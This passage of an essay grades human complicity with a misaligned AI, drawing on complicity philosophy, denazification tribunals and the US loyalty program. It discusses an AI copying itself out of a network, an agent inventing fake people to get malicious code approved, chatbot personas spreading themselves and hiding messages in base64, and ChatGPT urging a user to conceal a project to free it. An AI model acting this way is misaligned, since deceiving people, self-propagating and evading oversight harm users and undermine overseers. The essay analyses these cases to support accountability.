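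Suppose an admirer sends an AI a stolen password that it never uses. Gardner would say she only attempted complicity. Kutz would call her complicit, as would Lepora and Goodin, who judge a contribution by what people could expect beforehand. Their view is better for grading the helper, because she made the same choice on the same evidence as someone whose password the AI did use. Gardner's view is better for deciding who should compensate the victims, since the admirer's password did them no harm.

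### Silence

The last three items on Aquinas's list (silence, not preventing and not denouncing) are failures to act. He thought they made someone liable only if that person was able to stop the wrong and had a duty to do so. His example is rulers, who are paid to uphold justice. Lepora and Goodin make a similar point about a swimmer who drowns off a crowded beach. Every good swimmer who watched may be to blame, but the lifeguard bears more of the blame.

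Gardner thinks someone can, in principle, be an accomplice merely by failing to prevent a wrong. But people usually have more control over their own conduct than over anyone else's, so they often do better to concentrate on their own. This explains why we more readily blame someone who sells an AI a password than someone who fails to stop the sale.

If an auditor whose job is to report problems in an AI's logs says nothing and the system keeps running, she contributes heavily to any harm it does. A cook who overhears in the company cafeteria that someone has switched off the AI's monitoring has no such duty and may not understand what he heard. He should still report it if he realizes that lives are at stake and he can safely make a phone call. Reporting isn't always safe, though, and Aquinas didn't expect people without a public office to risk their lives by denouncing a thief.

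Silence about a problem may sometimes contribute nothing to it. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, call it "acquiescence" when someone knows about a problem and allows it without causing any of it. They describe a fertility doctor who doesn't use questionable extra treatments himself but says nothing about colleagues who do. They think he still has some responsibility to act.

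Silence about an AI's wrongdoing can have an effect that silence about a person's wouldn't, because it can shape the AI's training. Suppose a company trains its system on tasks the system has completed successfully. A tester notices that the system lied to finish one task but lets it pass. The lie then goes into the training data as part of a success, and the next version may lie more often. The tester only condoned a lie that had already been told, but by doing so he may have contributed to later ones.

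### Staying inside to restrain it

Some people who help a harmful project say they stayed to limit the damage. This excuse is the hardest to judge because it is sometimes true. Oskar Schindler consorted with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort, but he also protected Jews, more than 1,700 according to the review of Lepora and Goodin's book. Lepora and Goodin regard him as complicit but think he did the right thing.

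Their longest example, the aid effort after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, is less clear. More than two million people fled the country, and the forces that had carried out the killing took control of refugee camps across the border, used the refugees as human shields and diverted aid. The United Nations refugee agency had militia leaders draw up the lists of people who should receive food. One nurse said, "I close my eyes and I treat people," which Lepora and Goodin see as connivance. Her employers knew too much for that description to fit them, so Lepora and Goodin class the aid organizations under complicity simpliciter. They still think it was right to provide medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic, but they also think organizations should refuse to take part when the harm outweighs the good.

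Gardner adds that an arms dealer can't justify a sale by saying that someone else would have made it, unless he sold the weapons to prevent that other sale. Similarly, an engineer who stayed for the salary can't later justify staying by pointing out that his replacement would have been more reckless. If he did stay to restrain the system, there should be evidence from the time, such as objections he raised, a launch he delayed or a colleague he told.

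A good motive isn't enough either, because a skilled person also makes the project more capable. Suppose a harmful AI project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if an engineer leaves and someone else takes her job. Her skill would raise that to 12% if she stayed but did nothing to restrain the project. If she has a one-in-four chance of preventing the disaster from inside, staying lowers the risk to 9%, so she does some good. If her chance is only one in ten, the risk is 10.8%, and she should leave. She breaks even at one in six. Her presence may also reassure regulators, which would raise the chance she needs to break even.

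People in her position have strong reasons to overestimate their influence, so she should decide in advance what would make her leave and tell someone outside the project what she decided. Her reason for staying can also stop applying. If she stayed to finish a shutdown switch and the company then canceled it, she needs a new reason to stay.

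## How denazification tribunals sorted people into five grades

Lepora and Goodin's formula is for judging one helper at a time. After the Second World War, the Allies occupying Germany wanted to judge millions of people who had supported the Nazis. In the American zone alone, more than 13 million people registered, and local tribunals placed over 600,000 of them in one of five grades. This was probably the largest attempt to grade complicity across a whole population.

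At first, American officers did the screening. People who held or wanted important posts filled in a long questionnaire, the *Fragebogen*, and the officers removed or barred those who had been active Nazis. *Denazification (Cumulative Review)* (1948), a report by the American military government, counts about 308,000 such cases by the end of May 1946. The officers decided only whether someone was fit for a particular job. In 1946 the Americans handed the work to the Germans, under a law that required a verdict on the person.

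### From registration form to appeal

The *Gesetz zur Befreiung von Nationalsozialismus und Militarismus* (1946), or Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism, took effect on March 5, 1946. A case could go through six steps:

1. Every German over 18 filled in a registration form, the *Meldebogen*. According to the State Archives of Bavaria, it asked about the person's career, income and property, when they had joined the Nazi Party or its organizations, and what rank they had held.
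2. A public prosecutor decided whether the law applied to the person and, if so, proposed a grade. If the person's office or membership was on a list attached to the law, the list largely dictated the charge.
3. The case went to a local tribunal, or *Spruchkammer*, which had a chairman and at least two assessors. They had to be at least 30 years old, know the district and have a reputation as opponents of Nazism.
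4. The most serious charges required an oral hearing, while the tribunal could decide lesser ones on paper. Anyone on the list had to prove that he belonged in a milder grade.
5. The tribunal voted in secret, gave brief written reasons and imposed sanctions. The grade went onto the person's identity card and into a register that anyone could read.
6. Either side could appeal within a month, and the minister in charge could order a new trial.

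Until the verdict was final, most former party members could do only "ordinary labor", which excluded any job that involved managing or hiring people. The ban did not cover businesses with fewer than ten workers.

### The five grades

The law defined each grade partly by the offices people had held and partly by what they had done and believed.

| Grade | Office or membership | Conduct and state of mind | Main penalties |
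|---|---|---|---|
| Major offenders | Leading posts in the party or the Nazi state. The list presumed this grade for all members of the Gestapo, the secret police | Committed political crimes against the regime's victims or opponents, took part in killing or torture in camps, or denounced people to the Gestapo for gain | Two to ten years in a labor camp, loss of nearly all property, no vote, no public office for life |
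| Offenders | The list presumed this grade for minor party officials and for anyone who joined the party before May 1937 | Substantially helped the regime, openly believed in it, promoted militarism or selfishly profited | Up to five years in a labor camp or other compulsory work, loss of some or all property, no vote, no public office for life |
| Lesser offenders | None of their own | Would count as offenders but deserved milder treatment, for example because they broke with Nazism early and clearly | Probation, usually for two to three years, in ordinary labor; payments to a reparations fund |
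| Followers (*Mitläufer*) | Nominal members and rejected applicants | Did no more than pay dues, attend compulsory meetings and carry out routine duties | Payments to the fund; civil servants could also lose rank or pay |
| Exonerated | Members, or others who looked like supporters | Actively resisted as far as they could, and suffered for it | None |

The law also says that membership alone should not decide how responsible someone was. Stadtgeschichte Linz's *De-nazification in Bavaria* calls this mixture of formal and individual guilt a contradiction in terms. That is too strong, because a judge can reasonably start with a person's rank and then look at his conduct. But someone had to investigate that conduct, and the tribunals had millions of cases.

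These grades don't match dupe, fellow traveler and committed ally. The law ranked profiteers, who helped only for personal gain, alongside convinced Nazis. The *Mitläufer*, or follower, roughly resembles a fellow traveler, but the law defined him by how little he contributed, regardless of what he knew. Someone who only paid party dues could be a follower whether he understood the regime perfectly or not at all.

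To get the lowest grade, a party member also had to have resisted the regime. A member who had harmed nobody but had not resisted was still classed as a follower. Helping the regime's victims counted in someone's favor only if he had done it repeatedly and from anti-Nazi motives, so an employer who protected a Jewish worker because he needed a welder would get no credit.

### A brewer's two verdicts

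*Zur Entnazifizierung im Landkreis Fürstenfeldbruck* (Bierl, 2007) describes the case of a brewer named Sedlmayr in a district near Munich. After his first hearing he was held in a labor camp, a penalty the law allowed only for the top two grades. In February 1947 his lawyer was among several who complained to the denazification ministry about a man named Loichinger. Officials there also wanted to get rid of Loichinger and asked the lawyers for damaging material. A few weeks later the minister suspended him. In June an appeal tribunal set aside the verdict on Sedlmayr and released him. His second hearing had a new chairman, and no former forced laborers came to testify against him. On September 8, 1947, the tribunal classed him as a follower.

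The evidence about Sedlmayr's past differed between his two hearings. The law classed anyone who had mistreated foreign civilians in breach of international law as a major offender, so testimony from forced laborers could have moved him up three grades.

Suppose another brewer joined the party in 1938, paid his dues and went only to compulsory meetings. He is a follower, but changing a single fact could move him:

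| If he had also, or instead... | His grade |
|---|---|
| Joined in 1933 | Offender, unless he proved otherwise |
| Made an excessive profit by buying a Jewish competitor's brewery in a forced sale | Offender, as a profiteer |
| Denounced a rival to the Gestapo to get his customers | Major offender |
| Fought the regime as best he could and gone to prison for it | Exonerated |
| Been born in 1920 | No trial, because of an amnesty |

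If he had joined in 1933 but broken openly with the party a year later, he might have been classed as a lesser offender. The date he joined was easy to find in a file but showed little about what he did. The denunciation would reveal far more, but proving it might require finding the rival or someone else who knew about it.

### Half a million followers

In *The Present Status of Denazification* (1950), John McCloy, the US High Commissioner for Germany, gives the totals up to September 30, 1950. Of the 13.4 million people who had registered, 3,669,239 were "chargeable", meaning that the law applied to them. Prosecutors amnestied about 2.5 million of them without trial and dropped another 250,000 cases. The tribunals dealt with nearly all the rest.

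| Tribunal's decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major offender | 1,698 | 0.2% |
| Offender | 22,598 | 2.4% |
| Lesser offender | 106,995 | 11.2% |
| Follower | 487,996 | 50.9% |
| Exonerated | 18,571 | 1.9% |
| Amnestied | 320,713 | 33.5% |

Without the amnestied cases, followers made up 77% of the verdicts. *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)*, from German History in Documents and Images, translates a slightly earlier official count that the historian Justus Fürstenau published in 1969. That count covers 950,126 tribunal cases up to August 1949 and also has 2.5% of people in the top two grades.

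### Why the grades slid downward

The military government compared charges with verdicts up to March 1947. Prosecutors had charged about 59,000 people as offenders. The tribunals confirmed that grade for 4,268 of them, raised 54 to major offender, and lowered almost 30,000 to follower. Of the roughly 124,000 people charged as followers, the tribunals placed fewer than 300 in a higher grade.

Part of this drop came from charging people by rank. Prosecutors had to follow the list whatever the evidence showed, so they charged even the lowest party officials as offenders. Most Germans thought such people were only followers, and tribunals later reduced a great many of these charges.

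Putting the burden of proof on the accused encouraged them to collect testimonials, even though it should have kept grades high. Friends, colleagues and clergymen wrote many of these letters, which Germans called *Persilscheine*, after the laundry detergent Persil, because they washed a person clean. Writing a false one was a crime, but a letter saying that a man had always been kind to his neighbors could be true and still leave out what he did at work.

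The tribunals' members were often neighbors too. McCloy describes a "big Nazi" who gave the party large sums and urged his workers to join, but treated people decently. He also describes a "little Nazi", perhaps a cobbler, who denounced people on his street. The tribunal might punish the cobbler more severely because its members knew whom he had hurt. They gave too little weight to contributions they hadn't seen, and McCloy thought it too much to expect them to reason that the big Nazi's money had helped men like the cobbler to flourish.

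The order of the cases made things worse. Regulations required tribunals to try the most serious cases first, but ordinary members wanted quick verdicts so they could return to their old jobs. People who expected severe punishment were in no hurry. In November 1946 only 36% of completed cases involved charges above follower. The military government calculated that the trials would take another eight and a half years at the pace of the following months.

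Amnesties reduced the backlog of cases. One in August 1946 covered people born after January 1, 1919, and another that December covered people with low incomes or severe disabilities, unless they faced one of the more serious charges. Amendments in October 1947 and March 1948 let prosecutors reduce charges to fit the evidence and lifted most job restrictions on people awaiting trial.

The delay helped the worst offenders most. By the time many serious cases came up, McCloy admits, Germans were "too tired of the whole business" to care much about the result. The Cold War had also begun, and the Western powers wanted a stable West Germany on their side.

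### The follower factory

The best-known critic of the tribunals is the historian Lutz Niethammer. He studied the American purge in Bavaria in *Entnazifizierung in Bayern* (1972), which was reissued in 1982 as *Die Mitläuferfabrik* ("The Follower Factory"). The new title refers to how the tribunals classified most people as followers, even though their pasts were very different.

He set out the politics behind it in *Clays Entnazifizierungsberater 1946/47*, an introduction to the papers of Walter Dorn, who advised the American general Lucius Clay on denazification. By late 1945, mass dismissals were crippling the German administration. Clay needed to let most nominal party members return to work, but he could not appear to make peace with the Nazis. In Niethammer's account, the new law let him rehabilitate them in the name of a great new purge. Dorn had urged the Americans to leave followers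 out of the law because their cases would overwhelm everyone with paperwork. He later pressed Clay to change the law, but Clay refused until the autumn of 1947.

Cases like Sedlmayr's, and the verdicts on serious offenders who gained from the delay, are better evidence for Niethammer's view than the number of followers. That number doesn't prove him right by itself, because if most party members had done little beyond paying dues, "follower" was the correct verdict for most of them. Bierl (2008) adds in his local study that minor local officials were the backbone of the regime. Grading them one by one runs into the problem of many hands.

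The tribunals can also be reasonably defended. Zarusky, Schrafstetter and Schlemmer (2021), in *After Nazism*, point out that the tribunals imposed substantial fines, kept former Nazis out of circulation in the crucial first years after the war, and made the regime's crimes public. By McCloy's count, they fined 572,993 people and restricted the employment of 125,510. He adds that making permanent outcasts of millions of former members and their families would have been indefensible. McCloy was defending his own government's policy, but *After Nazism* largely supports him on the temporary removals, though it concedes that many major offenders got off lightly.

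So the tribunals were better at removing people from office for a time, and letting most of them back in, than at measuring guilt. An employer dealing with people who helped a misaligned AI may also have to choose between these aims. If securing the system is urgent, the employer can restrict access quickly without claiming that everyone who loses it is guilty.

### Lessons for any graded system

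Rank is useful for deciding whom to investigate first, but it is a poor basis for presuming guilt. Suppose an AI has been copying itself out of a company's network. An investigator could start with everyone who had administrator access. If she presumed they were all allies, she would spend months moving them to lower grades and might overlook a contractor who had borrowed a password. The German list had gaps of this kind. Hans Globke, who had co-written a legal commentary on the Nuremberg race laws, never joined the Nazi Party, and later became chief of staff to West Germany's first chancellor.

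The investigator should also avoid suspending everyone until their cases are decided, because those with the least to fear will then press hardest to go first. It would be better to let suspects keep working under supervision and start with the gravest cases, while witnesses are still available. She should look for people the suspect may have harmed, since he has no reason to bring them forward. A colleague's letter deserves weight if it reports something the colleague saw, such as an objection the suspect raised on a particular day, but not if it only praises his character.

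A single grade also doesn't show why someone received it. A tribunal might call a person a "follower" because he had done little, because the witnesses had gone home, or because it wanted to clear its backlog. Separate findings on what he did, knew and wanted would let a later reader see the reasons for the grade and correct it if new evidence turned up.

Grades from different systems may not be comparable either. In the British zone, the military government dealt with the top two groups itself and published no figures for them. Everyone else was graded lower as a result, and German authorities there exonerated many people who would have been classed as followers in the American zone. Likewise, one AI company might call someone an "ally" while another calls the same person a "fellow traveler" because it reserves "ally" for people who go to prison.

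The lesser offender grade may be the most useful one to copy, because it was provisional. A tribunal set a probation period and assigned the final grade according to how the person behaved during it. This approach would suit an engineer who has explained away several warnings and now says he understands his mistake. His employer could suspend his power to approve changes for a year, keep him on other work, and see how he responds to the next warning.

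## How loyalty investigations confused sympathy with guilt

The German tribunals judged people who had supported a regime that no longer existed. The American loyalty program, which began in 1947, looked for federal employees who might later help a foreign government. Its investigators often had no act to judge, so they examined which groups employees had joined, whom they knew and what they thought.

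### From loyalty boards to security risks

President Harry Truman hesitated to set up the program because he feared for employees' civil liberties, according to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. But fear of communism was growing, and Republicans had just won control of Congress. His order, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Executive Order 9835* (1947), required an investigation of everyone entering civilian federal employment. The FBI also checked the names of existing employees against its files. A suspected employee could have a hearing before his department's loyalty board and appeal to a central Loyalty Review Board. The government could dismiss him if it had "reasonable grounds" for believing he was disloyal.

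The order listed six kinds of evidence. Five mostly concerned conduct, such as spying, leaking documents or advocating revolution. The sixth was membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, any organization the Attorney General had designated as subversive. The first list named 93 organizations, many already defunct, according to historian Ellen Schrecker's *The Attorney General's List of Totalitarian, Fascist, Communist, Subversive, and Other organizations* (1994). It eventually grew to almost 300. History News Network's *The Attorney General's List of Subversive Organizations* reports that the government published the groups' names without first giving them notice, a hearing or specific charges.

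In April 1951, Truman's *Executive Order 10241* made it easier to dismiss employees by requiring only a "reasonable doubt" about their loyalty. In a criminal trial, reasonable doubt protects the defendant, but here it counted against the employee. *Jason v. Summerfield, Postmaster General*, a 1954 case, concerned a postal employee whom the Review Board had cleared under the old standard in November 1950. The government then judged him again under the new one.

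President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 Executive Order 10450 abolished the Review Board and let department heads dismiss anyone whose removal they thought advisable for national security. The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956) describes some of the results. The State Department cleared Wolf Ladejinsky, but the Department of Agriculture then suspended him. The Air Force removed a reserve officer, Milo Radulovich, because his sister was a communist.

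Congress ran its own investigations, including those of the House Un-American Activities Committee and Senator Joseph McCarthy. Under Truman's order, investigators had to consult the House committee's files, so an accusation made at a hearing could become part of someone's loyalty case. Congress also sought information from the executive branch. An April 1952 letter (Truman Library, 1952) describes a subcommittee's request for the names of all current and former State Department employees who had been under investigation.

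Between 1947 and 1956 the government screened more than five million workers. It dismissed about 2,700, and about 12,000 resigned. The resignations are hard to interpret. The State Department's loyalty board said that employees facing serious charges had sometimes resigned before it could decide their cases, but innocent employees might also have resigned to avoid a hearing.

Later totals are even less useful, because they mixed disloyalty with other problems. Time reported that the 2,200 people removed by the Eisenhower administration included drinkers and debtors. The Civil Service Commission later counted 8,008 "security risks" who had left the government. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*, 5,912 of those cases did not involve loyalty.

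### The case against Dorothy Bailey

Dorothy Bailey trained staff at the United States Employment Service. In July 1948 a regional loyalty board told her it had information that she had been a member of the Communist Party and of two organizations on the Attorney General's list, and had associated with known communists. She denied nearly all of it under oath. She admitted that she had briefly belonged to one of the listed groups, the American League for Peace and Democracy, and said she had attended one communist meeting in 1932, for a college seminar on party platforms.

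Her pastor and three officials from her agency testified for her, and about 70 people submitted supporting statements. Some of this evidence concerned her political conduct as well as her character. In 1940, while the Soviet Union had a pact with Nazi Germany, she had criticized the Soviet position. She had also urged her union's officers to swear that they were not communists.

Nobody testified against Bailey. The boards relied on FBI reports of unsworn statements by unnamed informants. One informant called her a party member on the basis of her "association with known Communists". Bailey asked whether the informants had been active in her union, which had factional quarrels. The Review Board's chairman, Seth Richardson, replied, "I haven't the slightest knowledge as to who they were."

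A member of the regional board also asked Bailey what she thought of the Red Cross's practice of segregating blood by race. Judge Henry Edgerton's dissent in her later court case, *Bailey v. Richardson*, quotes similar questions from other loyalty hearings. Boards asked employees which books and magazines they read, and why they owned records by the singer Paul Robeson, a well-known Soviet sympathizer.

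Bailey lost her job in 1949. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal two to one in *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950), but struck down her three-year ban from federal employment. Judge Barrett Prettyman wrote that the Soviet government's most successful recent method was to infiltrate other governments with "its sympathizers". In his view, nobody had a right to a government job, and the President could dismiss someone he reasonably suspected without exposing his informants. The Supreme Court then split evenly, which left the ruling in place.

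Prettyman's argument is good for jobs in which one disloyal person could do great damage. But Bailey's job gave her no secrets to betray, as Edgerton pointed out. Besides declining to employ her, the government also formally found reasonable grounds to think her disloyal. The legal scholar Harry Kalven quotes the Review Board's chairman as saying that such a finding meant a man was "ruined everywhere and forever". In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court moved toward Edgerton's view by limiting security dismissals to jobs that affected national security.

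### Where the Supreme Court drew the line

Bailey denied that she had ever been a communist, but the Supreme Court also had to decide what a state could do to people who had joined a suspect group. Oklahoma required its employees to swear that they had not belonged to any listed organization in the past five years. In *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952), the Court struck down the oath because it treated people who had joined innocently like those who knew the group's purpose. The Court noted that a group can become subversive, or stop being subversive, after someone joins. It quoted J. Edgar Hoover, who had told Congress that some loyal young Americans had been "trapped" into joining.

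In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the case of Junius Scales, who had received a six-year prison sentence for his membership in the Communist Party. The Court upheld his conviction, but only because the jury had found that he was an active member, knew the party advocated violent revolution, and specifically intended to bring one about. A member who wanted only to advance the party's lawful aims might be "foolish, deluded, or perhaps merely optimistic", but was not a criminal. The Court also said that Marxist textbooks, secret meetings and expressions of sympathy for the Soviet Union could support other evidence that the party advocated illegal action, but could not prove it by themselves.

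Five years later, a Quaker teacher challenged an Arizona law that threatened employees with dismissal and prosecution for knowingly belonging to a group whose aims included violent revolution. In *Elfbrandt v. Russell* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it also covered members who did not share that aim.

| The member | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know what the group was for | *Wieman* | The state could not bar him from its jobs for belonging |
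| Knew, but did not intend to further its illegal aims | *Elfbrandt* | The state could not use his membership to fire and prosecute him |
| Was active, knew, and intended to further them | *Scales* | The government could imprison him |

The *Elfbrandt* majority went too far when it said that people who don't share a group's unlawful purposes or take part in its unlawful activities "surely pose no threat". An engineer who explains away an AI's warning signs may do great harm without sharing its aim or breaking any law. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that a state should not have to keep knowing members in its police force or on its governor's staff. His point is reasonable for sensitive jobs, but the Arizona law covered every state employee.

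These cases suggest that knowing collaboration begins when someone who understands a harmful aim acts to advance it. The Court also required intent, because membership alone may show only that a person agrees with a group. Someone who gives an AI a stolen password has done more than join a group, and accomplice law sometimes allows him to be convicted based on what he knew, without proof of intent. The cases don't bind private employers, but an AI company has the same reason to distinguish people who joined a group from people who helped it do harm.

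### Why most suspects would be loyal

Even a fair and accurate test can flag more innocent people than guilty ones when almost everyone who takes it is innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 of five million employees is disloyal, and that a test catches 90% of the disloyal employees and wrongly flags 2% of the loyal ones.

| | Disloyal | Loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 99,900 |
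| Not flagged | 500 | 4,895,100 |

Only about 4% of the people flagged are disloyal. Lowering the standard of proof, as Truman did in 1951, can reduce that share. If the test then caught 95% of the disloyal and flagged 5% of the loyal, it would flag 250 more disloyal employees and 149,850 more loyal ones. Less than 2% of the people flagged would then be disloyal.

A second test of the same quality, given to the people flagged by the first, would help a great deal. It would leave 4,050 disloyal and 1,998 loyal suspects, so about two-thirds would be disloyal. But this works only if the second test uses independent evidence, and the five or six reports against Bailey from supposedly reliable informants may all have repeated the same gossip.

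The real program flagged far fewer people than this example does. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* gives an early count in which 6,344 of about 2.1 million employees needed further investigation. If 1 in 1,000 employees had been disloyal and the checks had missed none of them, about a third of those 6,344 would have been disloyal. In 44 cases, the employee merely had the same name as a suspect. The boards had decided 1,092 cases and found 59 people disloyal, but nobody knows how many of those findings were correct.

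### The spies were real

While the loyalty boards were asking about books, American codebreakers were finding actual spies. The National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019) describes how the US Army began studying intercepted Soviet telegrams in 1943. The project, later called Venona, ran until 1980 and translated about 3,000 messages. It exposed Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg, who had helped the Soviet Union spy on the atomic bomb project, and confirmed much of what the former Soviet courier Elizabeth Bentley had told the FBI. The public saw the first translations only in 1995.

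In their book on Venona, the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr count 349 people in the United States who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Many were members of the American Communist Party. The historians think there were more, since most of the Soviet messages remained unread.

Having a code name in the telegrams did not mean someone was a spy, since President Roosevelt had one. The National Security Agency (1995) warns in an internal history that some people mentioned in them were public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned, and that others may have been working for the FBI.

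Haynes and Klehr describe a Soviet espionage "onslaught", which makes the government's alarm look reasonable. Schrecker has doubted that the threat was serious enough to justify the government's response, and *Whitewashing Reds*, a Wilson Quarterly review of another Haynes and Klehr book, criticizes her for it. Replying to Haynes and Klehr in *The Nation*, Schrecker and Maurice Isserman cautiously accepted that many communists had taken part in espionage, but denied that firing kindergarten teachers, librarians and longshoremen for communist sympathies had made the country safer.

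Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different people. Party membership was a good reason to look closely at someone who worked on the atomic bomb, but it was weak evidence that any particular member was a spy. By Hoover's figures, the party had 80,000 members in 1944. Even if all 349 people had belonged that year, they would have been fewer than 1 in 200 members. The true share could be higher, given the unread messages, but it would have to be many times higher before membership alone made someone a likely spy.

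Rechecking people did sometimes catch a real offender. U.S. News & World Report's *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ* (1956) gives the example of Joseph Petersen, whom investigators had cleared under Truman. The recheck under Eisenhower caught him, and he went to prison. But Petersen, a codebreaker, had passed secrets to the Netherlands, so questions about communist friends would not have exposed him.

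### When the suspected sympathy is for an AI

An AI company that suspects an insider could easily make the mistake of starting with people's opinions. Suppose one of its 2,000 employees is secretly helping a misaligned AI, and 200 employees think AI systems may deserve moral consideration. Even if the helper is certain to be one of the 200, the other 199 have done nothing wrong. The same goes for employees who want faster AI progress or think AI systems will one day succeed humanity. An investigator should start with the act, for example by finding out whose account copied the files. If the records point to one person, her writings may then help explain why she did it.

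Asking about opinions also favors people who lie. A committee of the Arizona legislature, quoted in *Elfbrandt*, observed that a communist trained in fraud would take any oath, while a loyal citizen might hesitate. Similarly, if a company made its staff swear that they put humanity first, a committed ally of a misaligned AI would sign readily, and the person who asked what the oath meant might just be a careful philosopher.

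Old opinions and memberships are even weaker evidence. If a woman joined a campaign to keep a chatbot running before anyone knew that it manipulated its users, her membership doesn't show that she approved of the manipulation.

Punishing sympathizers might also make some of them more committed. No good evidence shows that the loyalty program turned anyone into a spy, but it did frighten people. Edgerton thought it pressed employees to express only the most orthodox opinions, and the Truman Library quotes a historical study that found the program's "chilling effect" reached far more people than were dismissed. If a company fires an engineer for defending AI rights, she loses her income and her colleagues, and the only people who still welcome her may be the AI's admirers. Her former colleagues will learn to keep quiet, including one who was about to admit that the system's behavior worried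 him. Restricting everyone's access to the most dangerous systems, whatever they believe, would be safer and could be done without accusing anyone.

Anonymous accusations would be more dangerous in a case involving an AI than they were in Bailey's. The agent in AISI's test invented two people to support its malicious code, and a similar agent could invent six informants to accuse the engineer who had noticed what it was doing. Edgerton accepted that investigators could use anonymous accusations as leads, but not as a substitute for evidence. An employer should at least confirm that the informants exist before acting on their reports.

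## The five test cases judged

The five invented cases assume that the AI is misaligned, so only the person remains to be judged. The short descriptions leave a lot out, so each verdict comes with a level of confidence and the fact that would change it most.

### The courier and the maintainer

The courier moved one sealed package. If the AI needed the package delivered, he contributed to the plan, even if someone else could easily have carried it. He knew nothing about the plan, and since couriers carry sealed packages every day, he had no suspicion to avoid looking into and nothing to justify. He could have refused, but the fee fully explains why he didn't. He is a blameless dupe. A judge can be very confident of this, because an AI gains nothing by telling a courier what he is carrying.

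The verdict would be different if he had asked the sender not to tell him what was in the package. But he would probably have suspected drugs or stolen goods, so a court might treat him as knowing about a crime even though he had no idea what the AI was doing.

The maintainer contributed far more, because his approval sent the change to every company that used his software. The people pressing him did not exist, and he had no easy way to discover that. He could have refused, as the maintainer in the AISI incident did, but weeks of pressure can wear a volunteer down without convincing him. He made a mistake if he read the code and missed the problem, and he was careless if he approved it unread to end the argument. In the second case, the companies might reasonably want a second person to approve changes. Neither makes him a fellow traveler, because he had no clear warning to explain away.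 We can call him a dupe with moderate confidence, but that would change if someone had told him that the code contained malware and he had approved it without checking.

### Texts that keep a persona going

The woman who spreads texts to preserve her chatbot has real counterparts. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described people who post online on behalf of chatbot characters that claim to be self-aware. She called these characters "Spiral Personas", after their quasi-religious interest in spirals. The phenomenon took off in April 2025, mostly among users of GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Users did several things for their personas:

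- They spread "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on a newer model, and about half worked.
- They made "spores", collections of text that define one particular persona so that it can continue in a new chat or on another company's model.
- They founded forums and websites and published manifestos, many of them meant to end up in the training data of future models.
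- They argued for AI rights, including a right to memory.

Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. When readers asked for numbers, she said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed, without much confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all. Her updated write-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, reports that about 30% of cases led to a project of some kind.

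Her sample leaves out everyone who kept quiet, and she searched mainly in communities where such posts were common. She saw few complete conversations and reported no interviews. Since chatbots wrote much of what these users posted, the posts are poor evidence of what the users believed. She first wrote that most cases were clearly parasitic, meaning the persona harmed the user while spreading itself, but softened this claim when a reader asked for her data.

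Another reader thought the users might see themselves as giving "humanitarian aid" to conscious beings in trouble. In this reader's view, calling them hosts of a parasite is like describing Christians as carriers of an unusual text without mentioning that they think it is true. Lopez agreed that most users act from altruism and curiosity, though she thinks the AI also inflates their sense of importance. But she replied that there could still be a parasite even if its hosts mean well. The reader's point matters more for grading the woman, because the grade depends on what she believed and wanted.

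*Persona Parasitology* argues that the pattern of text is what reproduces, so a persona could be sincerely friendly and still belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes similar talk of resonance and persistence in ideas that spread between AI models. *Persona Parasitology* also admits that the analogy to parasites may fail, since texts can recombine more freely than a parasite's genes and companies replace their models within months. One of Lopez's readers thought the impulse came from users, and that the chatbot reflected and amplified their half-formed ideas. In the woman's case, the chat log could help settle this by showing who first proposed spreading the texts.

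Some users may not have known what they were passing on. In one exchange that CivAI describes, two personas switched to base64, a common way of encoding text, while their users presumably kept copying the messages back and forth. When Lopez decoded the messages, she found a rule against lethal force, and later a schedule for posting on social media and a plan for recruiting helpers. Those users were like the courier with his sealed package, except that they could have decoded the messages with a free online tool.

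### Rescuers and campaigners

James, a married father in upstate New York who works in technology, came to believe in 2025 that ChatGPT was conscious. Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* reports that he spent nine weeks trying to free it and bought a computer for nearly $1,000. ChatGPT coached him through the setup. He told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, and ChatGPT approved of this story because "it buys us time". NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) adds that he hid the project from OpenAI, which he feared would shut it down.

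He now calls the experience a delusion. The files that make up the model stayed on OpenAI's computers, so he could not have moved ChatGPT into his basement and contributed nothing to any escape. He acted covertly and knew the company would object. But he was much closer to a dupe than to an ally, because he was badly wrong about what he was helping. He now thinks an earlier conversation had led the chatbot to role-play.

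The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o mostly worked in the open. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that by then only 0.1% of users chose it each day. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first protest, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other tasks.

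For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In 46% of the posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted to keep or regain access. Only 3.5% contained a request for long-term preservation or a version that people could run themselves. Wu used a small OpenAI model to sort the posts and has not finished checking the results.

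One petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to release the model publicly. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for street protests at the company's offices. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people making their own substitutes.

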